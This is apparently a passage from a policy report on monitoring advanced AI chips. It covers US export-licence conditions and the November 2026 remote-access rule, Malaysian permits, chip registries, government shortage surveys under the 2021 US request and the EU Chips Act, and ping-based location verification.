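- Show that China and Macau will receive no more than 50% of the computing power that US customers have received from the same chip.
- Certify, with supporting data, that it will not fill the Chinese order if doing so would delay any US customer's order for any of its advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times.
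- Certify that the order will not take foundry capacity away from similar or better chips for US users.
- Describe how the buyer will screen its own customers and physically protect the chips.
- List the intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

The applicant also confirms that the chips are not for military use. If the buyer runs a cloud service, it may not pass on model weights trained on the chips to anyone the application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees. (Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model.)

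Every shipment then goes through an independent testing laboratory. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, carry out the tests there and have no financial stake in the deal. It checks that the chips perform as the application describes, but may test only a sample of each batch. The exporter sends the resulting certificate to BIS before export. BIS can withdraw a laboratory's qualification at any time, so it can probably interrupt a series of shipments quickly, at least until the exporter finds another laboratory.

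Most of this information is current when it arrives, but the list of remote users can go out of date within hours of the chips being switched on. The laboratory can't help keep the list current because it tests chips and doesn't check customers.

BIS expected the rule to add roughly 100 applications a year, or two a week, which is few enough for staff to examine each one closely. A single application may cover a very large number of chips, however. BIS says it will routinely confirm the certifications by "any methods it deems appropriate", which does not specify how often it will inspect an exporter's books.

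### What would reveal a breach of the cap

The introduction to the January rule describes the cap as half the quantity shipped to US customers, while the regulation itself measures it by total TPP. For a single chip model, both methods give the same limit. If US customers have received 1 million chips, China may receive 500,000.

The US total runs from the chip's first commercial shipment to the date of the licence application, so the cap does not limit the speed of exports. A company could use the whole allowance, built up over years of US sales, in one month of exports to China. The allowance also can't shrink unless chips are returned, so a licence that fits under the cap on the day of the application will still fit a year later.

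To check whether exports are within the cap, BIS needs to know how many chips US customers have received for use in the United States and how many have gone to China and Macau. It can calculate the second figure from its own licences and export declarations. If several companies apply to export the same chip, each might claim the same unused allowance, but BIS can catch this by adding up the applications. BIS would therefore detect an honest application that exceeds the cap before any chips leave.

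The US figure is much harder to check, because a sale within the United States needs no export licence and produces no export declaration. BIS mostly has to rely on the exporter's count. If a company reported 1 million US chips when the true number was 800,000, BIS would allow 500,000 exports instead of the correct cap of 400,000. Trade statistics would show nothing wrong, even if they listed the chip by name, because China would receive exactly the licensed number. Only a comparison with the company's invoices and its customers' records would expose the false count. The rule sets no date for such a comparison and requires no periodic report on the cap after the application.

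Smuggling chips out of the United States can also inflate China's legal allowance. Suppose a US company buys 10,000 H200s, claiming it will use them in the US, but secretly sends them to China. If the seller counts them as chips for US use, the allowance rises by 5,000, on top of the 10,000 chips China has already received.

An outsider would have little chance of spotting a breach, because Nvidia's accounts do not report H200 units by place of use and US trade statistics do not separate the H200 from other processors. An investigative reporter might still find a breach by obtaining the order book.

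The promise not to delay US orders is harder to test than the cap. BIS would need the promised and actual delivery dates for every US order, and a breach might not appear until a US delivery runs late, months after the Chinese shipment. The seller could then blame a shortage of memory or packaging, perhaps truthfully. To test the foundry promise, BIS would also have to work out what the factory would have made without the Chinese order. Even if BIS received a copy of the order book every month, the cause of a delay could still be disputed.

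### What foundries have to report

A different rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), concerns foundries. It addresses customers who order advanced chips while lying about what the chips can do or who they are for. Companies have had to comply with its new requirements since 31 January 2025.

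A foundry can't always tell whether a chip will exceed the export threshold, either by itself or once packaged. BIS told foundries to be suspicious of products with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, but it later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the threshold. A customer might order a modest chip and have another company package it into a much more powerful product. Contracts can also prevent the foundry from examining the design file.

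Under the rule, certain advanced chips are presumed to be controlled. A foundry can overcome this presumption if BIS has approved the designer, if an approved packaging company confirms the details, or if the designer meets the criteria for an "authorized" designer. The checks rely on facts that the manufacturers can verify, such as the production process and transistor count.

BIS also wanted better reporting of transactions with newer customers, who may pose a higher risk of diversion. These reports help BIS find a suspicious designer before there are any finished servers to smuggle. They do not cover all AI chips, since established designers such as Nvidia account for most production and are not the main concern. The rule would have to cover every customer to provide the factory count that a complete registry needs.

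In November 2026, BIS narrowed the ways to overcome the presumption. Designers located in China or several other groups of countries, or with an ultimate parent from any of them, can no longer overcome it, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

A Chinese company that couldn't buy a controlled chip could often rent one in another country. BIS had advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends nothing to the user (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

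The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November, three days after its release. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to or for companies based in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. The same applies to companies with a parent company in one of those places.

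Twelve million TPP is about 750 H100s, a small fraction of the number in a large AI data centre. With chips three times as powerful, about 250 would reach the threshold. An operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing the work among connected sites, because the rule adds together "linked data centers" that share workloads as one system.

It is less clear whether the threshold applies to each customer separately or to all customers combined. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the threshold as computing power supplied to one company and advises operators to track each customer group. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) refers to companies in the plural. If ten unrelated Chinese customers each rent 100 H100s, counting them separately might leave the data centre under the threshold, while counting them together would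 put it over.

### Ownership checks and changes of use

The supplier has to find out how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Holland & Knight. Katten add that the supplier can still resolve the doubt before going ahead.

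The checks also have to cover more than the company that signs the rental contract, because a licence may be necessary if a customer in an unrestricted country trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. In principle this requirement covers a middleman who rents a GPU in Singapore on a Chinese company's behalf, but the data centre has to get the middleman to say truthfully who the GPU is for.

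These checks happen when somebody sells hardware, but cloud customers can change between sales. BIS therefore treats a change from a permitted to a prohibited use as a new transfer of the chip, even if the chip doesn't move. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the operator then needs BIS's authorisation. Suppliers have to warn buyers about this requirement.

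Suppose a data centre operator rents 700 H100s to a Chinese company, and the company asks for another 100. The operator can see from its billing system that this would cross the threshold, and an honest operator would apply for a licence first. If the operator doesn't apply, BIS gets no automatic alert. BIS may find out from a tip, or when the operator next buys chips and a supplier asks about its customers, and either could take months.

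Under the rule, a data centre that was already providing a "significant" volume of computing power to restricted companies has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if it wants to continue. The applications could give BIS its first systematic view of how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad. The view will be incomplete, because an operator that doesn't apply may have no such customers, may have dropped them, or may be ignoring the rule.

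The rule's scope and legal basis are also uncertain. It does not define "significant volume" for existing arrangements, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), although the 12 million TPP threshold is a natural guess. WilmerHale questions whether Congress has given BIS the power to regulate computing services, because a bill to grant that power, which BIS supported, has not become law. An operator that expects the rule to fail in court may be slower to disclose its customers.

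### Five newly licensed countries and a monthly report

The same rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Several of the best-known cases involved these countries, including those of Megaspeed in Singapore and OBON in Bangkok. BIS will now see such sales in advance and consider each application individually.

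A large exemption covers recipients that are headquartered in the United States or whose ultimate parent is. A US cloud company can therefore keep adding chips to its Malaysian data centres without waiting for a licence, as long as BIS receives a monthly report of the shipments.

Law firms' summaries differ slightly on who must file it. Katten's article names the US-headquartered recipient in its key takeaways but the exporter in its detailed account. Greenberg Traurig and A&O Shearman also name the exporter. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) has the fullest description and names the exporter, re-exporter or transferor. The duty therefore appears to fall on whoever makes the particular transfer, which makes sense because a US manufacturer may not know about a later transfer between two companies in Malaysia.

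According to Greenberg Traurig, each report names the parties, their roles and headquarters, and the ultimate parents of the recipient and end user. It also gives the final destination, the product name and model code, the total processing performance (TPP), and the quantity and date of each transfer.

The parent company may be the most useful item, since an address alone would make Nvidia's two Chinese-owned customers in California look American. However, the list has no serial numbers, so if BIS later finds a server in Shanghai, the monthly reports could show who received that model but could not link that server to a sale.

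According to Katten, the report is due by the first business day of the month after the transaction. If shipments are spread evenly over the month, the average delay is about 16 days. A shipment on 1 December 2026 can go unreported for 34 days, until Monday 4 January 2027. One on 31 December has to appear in the same report, four days later.

That is quick enough to show a build-up in one country over several months, but a dishonest recipient has about a month to move a shipment before BIS learns of it. Under the exemption, BIS therefore gets a record of exports afterwards instead of deciding beforehand whether to allow them. This rests on the assumption that US companies are less likely to divert chips, which is probably right for the largest cloud companies.

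### Malaysia's permits and planned disclosures

In July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry announced that exports, transhipments and transits of high-performance US-origin AI chips would need a permit, with immediate effect. The ministry based this on a provision of the country's strategic trade law that requires at least 30 days' notice when a company knows or suspects that an unlisted item will be misused.

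Thirty days is long enough to check an address, ask the US authorities about a buyer or visit a warehouse. But like every other permit, this one depends on the exporter's declaration. It should at least make enforcement simpler, because officers who find AI chips leaving without a permit don't first have to prove where the chips were going.

The permit covers chips leaving the country, while the planned disclosure of data centre operators' GPU imports and electricity use would cover chips entering it. The government expects to introduce a bill in 2027, so the full system is unlikely to detect anything before then.

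Together, the two records would show roughly how many chips should still be in the country. If operators have imported 100,000 controlled chips and the ministry has permitted the export of 10,000, about 90,000 should remain, apart from any that broke, and inspectors could ask where they are. This would be more useful than comparing the value of Malaysia's server exports with the value China records, because the records would show the number of chips and the companies responsible.

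Electricity use alone cannot replace the import count. If a site uses an average of W kilowatts, and each chip accounts for w kilowatts when it is working at full load, including its share of the server and cooling, then the number of chips is roughly

N = W / (w × u),

where u is the average load as a fraction of the maximum.

Outsiders usually know neither w, the power each chip needs at full load, nor u, the average share of that power it draws. A site using 10 megawatts would have 8,000 chips if each needed 1.25 kilowatts and all ran at full load, but 16,000 if they averaged half their maximum draw. If it used newer chips that needed 2 kilowatts each and ran at full load, it would have only 5,000, though these might provide more computing power than the 8,000 older ones. Ordinary servers and storage also use electricity, and chips in a warehouse use none.

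Small losses of chips would also be hard to detect from a site's total power use. Removing 400 chips from a 100-megawatt site would cut its power use by about half a megawatt, or 0.5%, which is less than a hot week or a quiet weekend might change it.

But electricity is a useful check on the other figures. If an operator has imported 20,000 chips that need 1.25 kilowatts each but draws only 10 megawatts, it must have many idle chips or have sent some elsewhere, and a visit could show which. The January US rule requires applicants to state the chip's peak power consumption, which removes some of the guesswork about w for H200s.

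### Chip registries

A chip registry would follow each chip for its whole life, which none of these records does. It is a database that gives each chip an identity and records its holder and every later transfer. The transfer notices that CNAS proposed in 2025 would supply much of this information. Scher and Thiergart's plan for an international agreement would also cover chips that never cross a border, because inspectors would need to know about those too.

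The existing US rules already contain parts of a registry. The monthly reports identify the parties and the model, and an H200 application gives a total for US sales. A registry would have to link these records to individual chips, add the missing domestic sales and keep tracking each chip after its first delivery.

Starting with new chips would be easiest, because the designer or packaging plant could enter each one before it entered the market. Rapid growth would soon reduce the importance of the older stock. If the world's compute grows 2.7 times a year, a registry of all new chips would cover about 63% of it after one year and 86% after two. (This assumes that every country takes part, including China, and ignores chips that owners retire. A US registry would cover less.)

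Governments usually hope a registry will give them real-time visibility of chips. That depends on somebody making a true entry each time a chip changes hands, which is harder to achieve than a fast database. Companies already exchange orders and delivery notices electronically, and a new entry could reach an official in seconds.

The few companies involved in manufacturing the chips could check their figures against one another's. The server maker could then record which chips went into which machine. After that, distributors, resellers and data centre operators would have to keep the records. A sensible design would require the seller to enter each sale and the buyer to confirm it, so that neither could record a transfer alone. The software could automatically reject a sale by someone who did not hold the chip, or flag a chip recorded at two companies.

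Suppose, though, that a reseller buys 1,000 chips, confirms receipt and secretly sends them to China. The reseller makes no further entry, and the real buyer has no reason to make one. The registry will continue to list the chips at the reseller's warehouse. That entry was true when the reseller made it, and the software has no inconsistency to detect.

When a reseller hides a sale, the delay in detecting it depends on when the next independent check takes place. If inspectors visit once a year, they will discover a missing chip after six months on average and after a year at worst, even if the registry records every honest transfer within a second. Asking the reseller to confirm its holdings each month would help little, since a reseller willing to hide a sale would probably also give a false confirmation.

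Inspectors must also confirm that the chip they find is the one in the registry. A printed serial number is not enough, because labels can be swapped, as allegedly happened in the Supermicro case. A secret key in the chip would be better evidence, if inspectors can connect to the chip and test it. Remote location checks might make such tests more frequent, at least for chips that are switched on.

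Honest mistakes would also take up staff time. Broadcom shipped about 8,700 of Google's TPUs a day in the third quarter of 2026. If 1% of the registry entries for those chips were wrong, 87 a day would need correcting, before counting resales or other companies' chips. Most corrections could be automatic, but a smuggler could try to pass off a missing crate as a clerical error.

Companies would also have reason to object, since a complete registry would reveal who was buying from whom. The agency could restrict access and publish only totals, but a theft of the database would still be serious.

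Even with these faults, a registry would speed up an investigation. In the Aperia case, matching the serial numbers took a journalistic investigation. With a registry, an official who found one server could identify its last declared holder within minutes and ask about the rest of the shipment. The same search would show the other chips the holder had declared, giving inspectors a list of places to visit next.

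## How governments monitor chip shortages

Governments monitor chip shortages by asking companies how many chips they have, how many they need and how long deliveries take, then adding up the answers. The totals can show that supply is running out without following individual chips, as a registry would, but they can't show where a particular chip went.

Almost all the experience with monitoring chip shortages comes from ordinary chips, such as the microcontrollers in cars and medical devices. The two main examples are a 2021 US survey and the EU Chips Act of 2023. Neither was designed for AI chips, but both cover stocks and deliveries, which governments mostly fail to see in the AI chip market. They also show how long it takes to collect such information.

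### The US survey of 2021

In 2021, carmakers produced nearly 8 million fewer cars than expected because they couldn't get enough chips, according to the US Department of Commerce. The causes were hard to identify because chip producers did not always know the real demand, and buyers did not always know where their chips came from.

In late September 2021, the department published a request for information, asking producers, buyers and intermediaries about inventories, demand and deliveries, as ITPro's *US companies have less than a five-day supply of semiconductors* describes. The department also asked producers to name the three largest customers for each product and explain how they allocated their output when demand exceeded it, which companies normally keep private.

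Replies were due on 8 November, and more than 150 arrived. The department released its findings on 25 January 2022, as Lazzaro (2022) reported. The US Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* gives these main results:

- For the chips that were hardest to get, buyers' median inventory had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than 5 days' in 2021.
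- Median demand for the chips that buyers highlighted was as much as 17% higher than in 2019.
- The main bottleneck was the capacity to make wafers. Chip factories had been running at over 90% of capacity since the second quarter of 2020.
- The worst shortages were of older types of chip, including microcontrollers, analog chips and the optoelectronic chips in sensors and switches.

None of these is an AI chip. Many of the microcontrollers had features of 40 to 250 nanometres and were made with technology that was many years old.

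The fall in inventories mattered because stock gives a buyer time to react. If a supplier stops for S days and a buyer holds enough chips for I days, the buyer goes without for about S − I days, ignoring chips already in transit and any substitutes. The department gave the example of an overseas plant that shuts for two to three weeks. A factory with 5 days' stock would stand idle for 9 to 16 days, while one with 40 days' stock would not stop. A warning would have to arrive within days to help the first factory.

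### How old the answers were

Knight pointed out in *US Commerce Department report highlights alarming chip inventory levels* that the inventory figure described September 2021, so it was at least four months old when the public saw it. Its exact age was 117 days if companies counted their stock on September 30 and 146 days if they counted it on September 1. That delay is about as long as the worst case for a quarterly report due 30 days after the quarter ends.

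Companies had about six weeks to reply, and the department then took 11 weeks to publish. Faster analysis could therefore have saved more time than a tighter deadline. But officials could read the replies as they came in, so they probably knew much of the content by mid-November.

Four-month-old data was still useful because the companies did not expect the shortage to end within six months. The department used the answers to choose which types of chip to work on with industry and to argue for $52 billion in subsidies for US chip production. A new factory takes years to build, so a few weeks' delay made little difference to that decision.

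A survey this slow would do worse with AI chips, because at recent growth rates it would miss more than a quarter of the stock.

The United States also had a faster system for detecting factory closures caused by COVID-19. The Commerce Department, the State Department and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention watched key chip factories abroad. Officials can learn of a closure this way without waiting for a questionnaire, but only if they already know which factories matter and what problems to look for.

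### What voluntary answers left out

The request was voluntary, although the commerce secretary had hinted that she might use compulsory powers if companies ignored it. Nearly all the major producers answered, but some companies did not, and others sent less complete answers. The department was still following up with both groups when it published the results, more than two months after the deadline.

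The best-known figure, the fall in inventories, also came from only 25 chip users, according to Knight, although there were 150 replies. If each company counted once, the median was the 13th-largest inventory, and a few more replies could have changed it. Struggling companies had more reason to reply. The figure covers only the chips these buyers found hardest to get, and they may have had plenty of others, so ITPro's headline that US companies had less than five days' supply is too broad.

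The published results did not show who was getting the scarce chips. TSMC said it had answered without disclosing data on specific customers. Without such data, officials can't easily spot double ordering, in which a nervous buyer places the same order with two suppliers and plans to cancel one. Both suppliers then report an order they can't fill, so the total overstates the shortage.

A similar survey of AI chips would need far fewer replies, because a handful of companies hold the records of important orders. But if even one of them refused to answer, much more of the data would be missing.

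### The EU Chips Act, step by step

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1781 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Chips Act, sets up a permanent system with compulsory powers, run by the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission is advised by the European Semiconductor Board, which it chairs and which includes representatives of all the member states. Most of the compulsory powers become available only after the Council, where national governments vote, has declared a crisis.

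| Step | What happens | Who has to agree | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine monitoring | The Commission follows early-warning indicators and invites companies to supply data | The Commission, after consulting the Board | No fixed frequency; a review of the indicators at least every two years |
| Alert | A national authority warns the Commission of a serious risk to supply | The national authority alone | "Without undue delay" |
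| Preventive action | The Commission calls an extraordinary Board meeting, talks to other countries and has key companies' readiness checked | The Commission | "Without undue delay" |
| Crisis stage | The compulsory powers become available | The Commission proposes it after consulting the Board; the Council decides by qualified majority | None for the decision; the stage lasts up to 12 months and is renewable |
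| Compulsory information request | Companies report their production capacity and current disruptions | The Commission, which drafts the request with the Board | Set in each request |
| Priority order | A factory has to make crisis goods before its other orders | The Commission, after consulting the Board and hearing the company | Set in each order |
| Common purchasing | The Commission buys chips on behalf of several countries | At least two member states ask, the Commission accepts, and the participants sign an agreement | None |

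For routine monitoring, the Commission relies mainly on public and commercial data. It and the member states can ask companies for more, but companies don't have to provide it. Companies also have no general duty to warn anyone that supplies are failing. However, if a foreign government sends an EU chip company a request for information, like the American one, the company must tell the Commission, which can then seek similar information itself.

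Chip shortages count as a crisis only if they are significant and prevent the supply, repair or maintenance of essential products for critical sectors, seriously harming those sectors. A shortage of AI chips that delayed the training of new models would almost certainly not qualify, though one that stopped hospitals from replacing equipment might.

The Commission also needs "concrete and reliable evidence" before it can propose a crisis stage, but it can demand evidence from companies only once that stage has begun. A qualified majority in the Council must then approve the proposal, which takes at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Governments can vote quickly when they agree, but they are not obliged to.

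Even a compulsory request is limited to production capabilities, capacities and current disruptions, and the Act does not mention buyers' stocks or the names of customers. On paper, the US requested more information about allocation in its voluntary survey than the EU can demand in a crisis. Companies that answer an EU request falsely or late face fines, but the US survey carried none.

The Commission can give priority orders only to factories that have a special status under the Act or that accepted public money on the condition that they could receive such orders. A factory can also refuse an order if it lacks the capacity. The EU depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for AI chips, so the Commission has no factory it could order to make them.

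The Council appears never to have activated the crisis stage. The closest the system has come to a full test was in 2025, when the Commission simulated a supply disruption with the member states before a real one occurred that autumn.

### The Nexperia dispute

Nexperia is a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese parent, Wingtech. It makes simple components such as diodes and transistors, and produced about 100 billion of them in 2022. Carmakers use large numbers of these components, which are cheap and unrelated to AI computing. Nexperia makes many of its wafers in Hamburg and Greater Manchester but finishes most of its chips in China.

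In late September 2025, the Dutch government used the 1952 Goods Availability Act to take control of important decisions at Nexperia, citing failings in how the company was run. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. The table counts the days from that ban.

| Date in 2025 | Event | Day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September | The Dutch minister of economic affairs issues the order | −4 |
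| 4 October | China bans exports by Nexperia's Chinese operations | 0 |
| 10 October | Nexperia tells carmakers and their suppliers that it can no longer guarantee deliveries | 6 |
| 12 October | The Dutch government makes its order public | 8 |
| 16 October | The European carmakers' association warns publicly that production could stop | 12 |
| 21 October | The EU trade commissioner raises the matter with China's commerce minister | 17 |
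| 1 November | China says it will consider exemptions | 28 |
| 8 November | The EU trade commissioner announces simpler Chinese export procedures for civilian uses | 35 |
| 19 November | The Dutch minister suspends the order | 46 |

Nexperia noticed the problem first, and its customers learned of it within a week of the ban. The Dutch government was already dealing with the company and may have known just as early. There is no public sign that the EU's early-warning indicators flagged the problem before the companies did. Alliancy's *Le Chips Act 2.0 veut relancer une ambition européenne déjà revue* argues that the dispute showed Europe lacked an effective monitoring system.

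That criticism is fair, although better indicators might not have given much more warning. Indicators track gradual changes in stocks, orders and prices, and this shortage came from a government decision that took effect on a single day. Monitoring could have helped more with estimating how long each carmaker could keep producing. Honda was already cutting production in North America by the end of October. A carmaker knows its own stock, but it may not know how many Nexperia parts are in a braking system it buys from a supplier.

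Using the Chips Act to answer that question would probably have taken too long. Suppose it had taken a national authority 3 days to alert the Commission, the Board 5 more to meet, the Commission 10 to gather its evidence, the Council 7 to vote, and companies 14 to reply. Even with these invented but fairly optimistic figures, the answers would have arrived on day 39, after China had eased the restrictions.

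The other emergency powers would have done little about the bottleneck. The factories that finished most of the chips were in China, where the Commission can't issue priority orders. The Commission could have bought replacement parts on behalf of several countries, but only after they had agreed on terms and it had run a procurement procedure. Carmakers would also have had to test the replacements before fitting them. Exports resumed because of negotiations, which the EU could hold without activating the crisis stage.

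The easing of official restrictions did not completely end the disruption, because Nexperia's European and Chinese operations were in dispute. The European side had stopped sending wafers to the Chinese plant in late October, and the Chinese operations have since operated almost as a separate company. Anyone monitoring the supply would have had to keep tracking deliveries even after the easing.

### The planned revision

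The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as Chips Act 2.0 and published on 3 June 2026, would replace the 2023 Chips Act. The Commission's evaluation of the 2023 Act concluded that the EU knew too little about chip supply chains to prepare well for a crisis, and that data collection remained fragmented and sensitive.

The most important change for response time is that the Commission could demand information before a crisis, after calling an extraordinary meeting of the Board and consulting it. In the Nexperia example, this would remove 10 days of gathering evidence and 7 days of waiting for the Council, so companies' answers would arrive on day 22 instead of day 39. They would still arrive after the carmakers' warning, but about two weeks before China eased its restrictions. The answers could also serve as the evidence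 for a crisis stage, which would remove the circular problem in the present Act.

The second change is an online platform where companies would share supply-chain data. The platform would combine the data into a model of the supply chain, test how the chain would cope with a shock and warn members of risks. Its legal representative would have to tell the Commission of current or expected disruptions without undue delay. Setting up and running the platform would cost about €70 million. Alliancy describes it as monitoring supplies in near real time, but the draft article does not specify how often companies would have to update their data.

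The platform is open only to companies that count as "domestic" under the proposal, so the leading AI chip designers would probably be outside it. But the Commission could send its early information requests directly to non-members that sell chips or services in the EU, which seems to include Nvidia. If there were a serious risk to the supply of AI chips in Europe, the Commission might therefore be able to ask Nvidia about its deliveries and fine it for a false answer. The proposal does not allow such requests merely to learn who is buying AI chips.

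The proposal would leave the crisis stage itself unchanged. One passage of the accompanying memorandum says that the Commission would activate it, but the draft article still leaves the decision to the Council. The Commission also plans a guide, due by the second quarter of 2027, to who does what before and during a chip crisis.

None of this was in force in December 2026. Parliament and the member states were aiming to agree on a text by the second quarter of 2027, according to OTS's *Regionen fordern Zwölf-Monats-Frist und eigenes Halbleiterbudget für Chips Act 2.0* (2026). Until they do, the Commission has to rely on voluntary answers outside a crisis.

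### The memory shortage of 2026

The memory chip shortage is much more closely tied to AI than the shortages of 2021 and 2025 were. AI processors need large amounts of high-bandwidth memory, and factories that switch to making it have less capacity for the memory in phones and ordinary computers. The Commission wrote in its June proposal that AI had caused a surge in demand for advanced processors and memory, which it expected to put more strain on supply chains.

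It is unclear whether any government has surveyed memory chip stocks and orders as thoroughly as the United States surveyed those of other chips in 2021. Surveying memory chips should be easier, because three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, make nearly all of the world's DRAM, the main type of working memory. Monthly figures from them on output and promised deliveries would cover most of the market.

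Governments can also use prices to detect shortages without asking companies for data. Market-data firms publish memory prices daily, so a sudden scarcity shows up within a day or two, much as the rise in GPU rental prices showed the shortage of AI compute. But prices reflect rumours as well as real shortages, and only the sellers' contracts would show whether a few large buyers have already reserved next year's output.

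The EU's emergency powers would help little here either. None of the three companies makes DRAM in the EU, so the Commission has no DRAM factory to send a priority order to. During a crisis stage, it could buy memory jointly for several countries, but it would be competing with AI companies that order far more.

Better data on memory could help with export controls. If an H200 exporter blamed a memory shortage for late deliveries to American customers, BIS could use the memory makers' figures to check whether the exporter had received less memory than it expected. The memory makers would have to agree to this use of their figures, or a law would have to require it.

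### Secrecy, and why the data has to come first

Chip companies object to routine reporting mainly because the data is commercially valuable. A foundry may make chips for competing companies, and a list of its orders would reveal their plans for new products. Suppliers who saw a buyer's chip inventory would know how badly it needs chips and could raise their prices. A broader objection is that companies know their own supply chains best, and that officials who intervene may make a shortage worse.

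The work of answering requests is a weaker objection, because even the total cost to companies would be very small compared with the cost of stopping a car factory. The Commission estimates that answering one request under the new rules would take a large company up to 10 person-days and cost about €2,800. If every company concerned had to answer, the total would be up to €1.34 million, which implies about 480 companies.

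The usual answer to the secrecy problem is to combine the data. On the EU's platform, members would see risks in the supply chain but could not trace them to individual companies. Members would also be exempt from the early information requests, which gives them a reason to join. But the Commission would then receive mostly combined data about the companies that know the most. Before a formal crisis, the assessments would at first be qualitative, so the Commission might learn that stocks of a component are "low" but not that they will run out in six days.

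Combined data is often enough to manage a shortage, where the main question is how many chips are missing. It is much less useful for tracking AI chips, where who holds the chips usually matters most. EU law also allows the Commission to use information collected under the Chips Act only for the purposes of that Act. If a shortage survey revealed a suspicious stock of AI chips, the Commission could not simply use the data in an export-control case.

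The argument for accepting some routine reporting is that emergency powers work quickly only if the means of collecting data already exist. An official with the legal right to demand stock figures still needs to know which companies to ask and whom to contact there. The companies also need to use the same units and part numbers, or officials can't combine their figures. The 2023 Act partly addresses this by requiring each country to keep a list of contacts at its chip companies, in a standard format. But the list doesn't show normal stock levels, so officials who see 5 days' stock in a crisis may not know whether companies usually hold 10 days' worth or 40.

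As a compromise, companies could keep their detailed figures in an agreed format and hand them over within a day or two of a defined event, such as a sudden export ban. Officials would need regular access only to totals. They would also have to rehearse the detailed request with companies occasionally, because a company that has never produced the figures may need weeks to do so.

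## Checking the location of installed chips

A registry lists a chip where its holder last declared it, so a reseller can hide a sale by not reporting it. A location check uses evidence from the chip or its network, and a company can repeat it daily without sending an inspector. The main method is ping-based location verification, also called delay-based location verification, which times signals between the chip and trusted servers to narrow down where the chip could be.

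### How a ping limits the distance

The trusted servers stand at known places, often in ordinary data centres. One check runs as follows:

1. A server sends the chip a challenge, a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns the result.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows that this chip made the reply after the challenge arrived.
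4. The server works out the round-trip time, from sending the challenge to receiving the reply.
5. Servers in other places do the same, and the chip has to be within the distance that each of them calculates.

If the signal travels at speed v and the round trip takes time t, the distance d between server and chip is at most

d ≤ v × t / 2.

The formula divides by two because the signal covers the distance twice. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 km away. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to that limit.

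The chip is usually much closer than the limit, because cables take detours and network equipment adds delay. The time the chip spends signing also raises the limit, and 3 ms of signing would add 300 km. A slow reply proves very little, because a chip in the next street might take 30 ms to answer over a busy network. The server can reduce this problem by sending many challenges and keeping only the fastest reply.

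The choice of v also matters. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an earlier study of the method, warns that private lines can be faster than ordinary internet traffic, so using a typical internet speed would be unsafe. A very cautious verifier could use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which no signal can exceed. The same 10 ms would then put the chip at most 1,500 km away.

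Pings locate a chip much less precisely than Apple's Find My locates a phone, although El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) likens the two. IAPS puts the precision of pings at roughly 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the calculation used and other conditions. CSET puts the best case at about 20 miles (32 km), according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

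### A chip declared to be in Singapore

Suppose a cloud company says a chip is in Singapore, and its fastest reply to a server there takes 2 ms. The chip is then within 200 km of the server. The nearest large part of China, the island of Hainan, is nearly 2,000 km away, and a signal would take about 20 ms to get there and back. One reply this quick is enough to show that the chip is not in China.

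Placing the chip within the 200 km circle doesn't show that it is in Singapore, because the circle also includes some Indonesian islands and the Malaysian state of Johor, across a narrow strait. If a second server in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km to the north-west, got a reply in 4 ms, the chip would be within 400 km of that city. This would rule out the south-eastern part of the first circle but not Johor. Even in CSET's best case of 32 km, the method couldn't reliably distinguish a data centre in Singapore from one in Johor.

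Now suppose someone moves the chip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore. The Singapore server would wait at least 26 ms for a reply. That delay would be suspicious, but a network fault could also cause it. A server in Hong Kong might get a reply in 1 ms, which would place the chip within 100 km of Hong Kong and be strong evidence of diversion. But few smugglers would let the chip reply, so the more likely sign is that the replies stop.

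IAPS adds that a lasting change in a chip's usual timing can be a clue that the chip has moved, though changes in the network can cause the same change in timing.

Pings are therefore well suited to checking whether a chip is outside China, but they are poor at identifying which building it is in and can't show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* argues that a chip's location means little without that context, and that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale. The first objection is right about rented chips. The second seems too strong if the aim is only to show that a chip isn't in a particular country, which takes far less precision than tracking it within a building.

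### From a missed reply to a detected diversion

Measuring a chip's location takes milliseconds, but detecting a diversion takes days or months. The delay depends on transport, storage, the interval between checks, the grace period for missed replies and the time needed to investigate. The table covers three cases, using invented but plausible figures: a weekly check, a 14-day grace period and 10 days to investigate.

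| Part of the delay | Installed chip removed, then silent | New chip diverted before installation | Diverted chip switched on in China and still answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport and storage before a check can reveal anything | 0 days | 90 days | 28 days |
| Wait for the next check | Up to 7 days | Up to 7 days | Up to 7 days |
| Grace period | 14 days | 14 days | None |
| Follow-up | 10 days | 10 days | 10 days |
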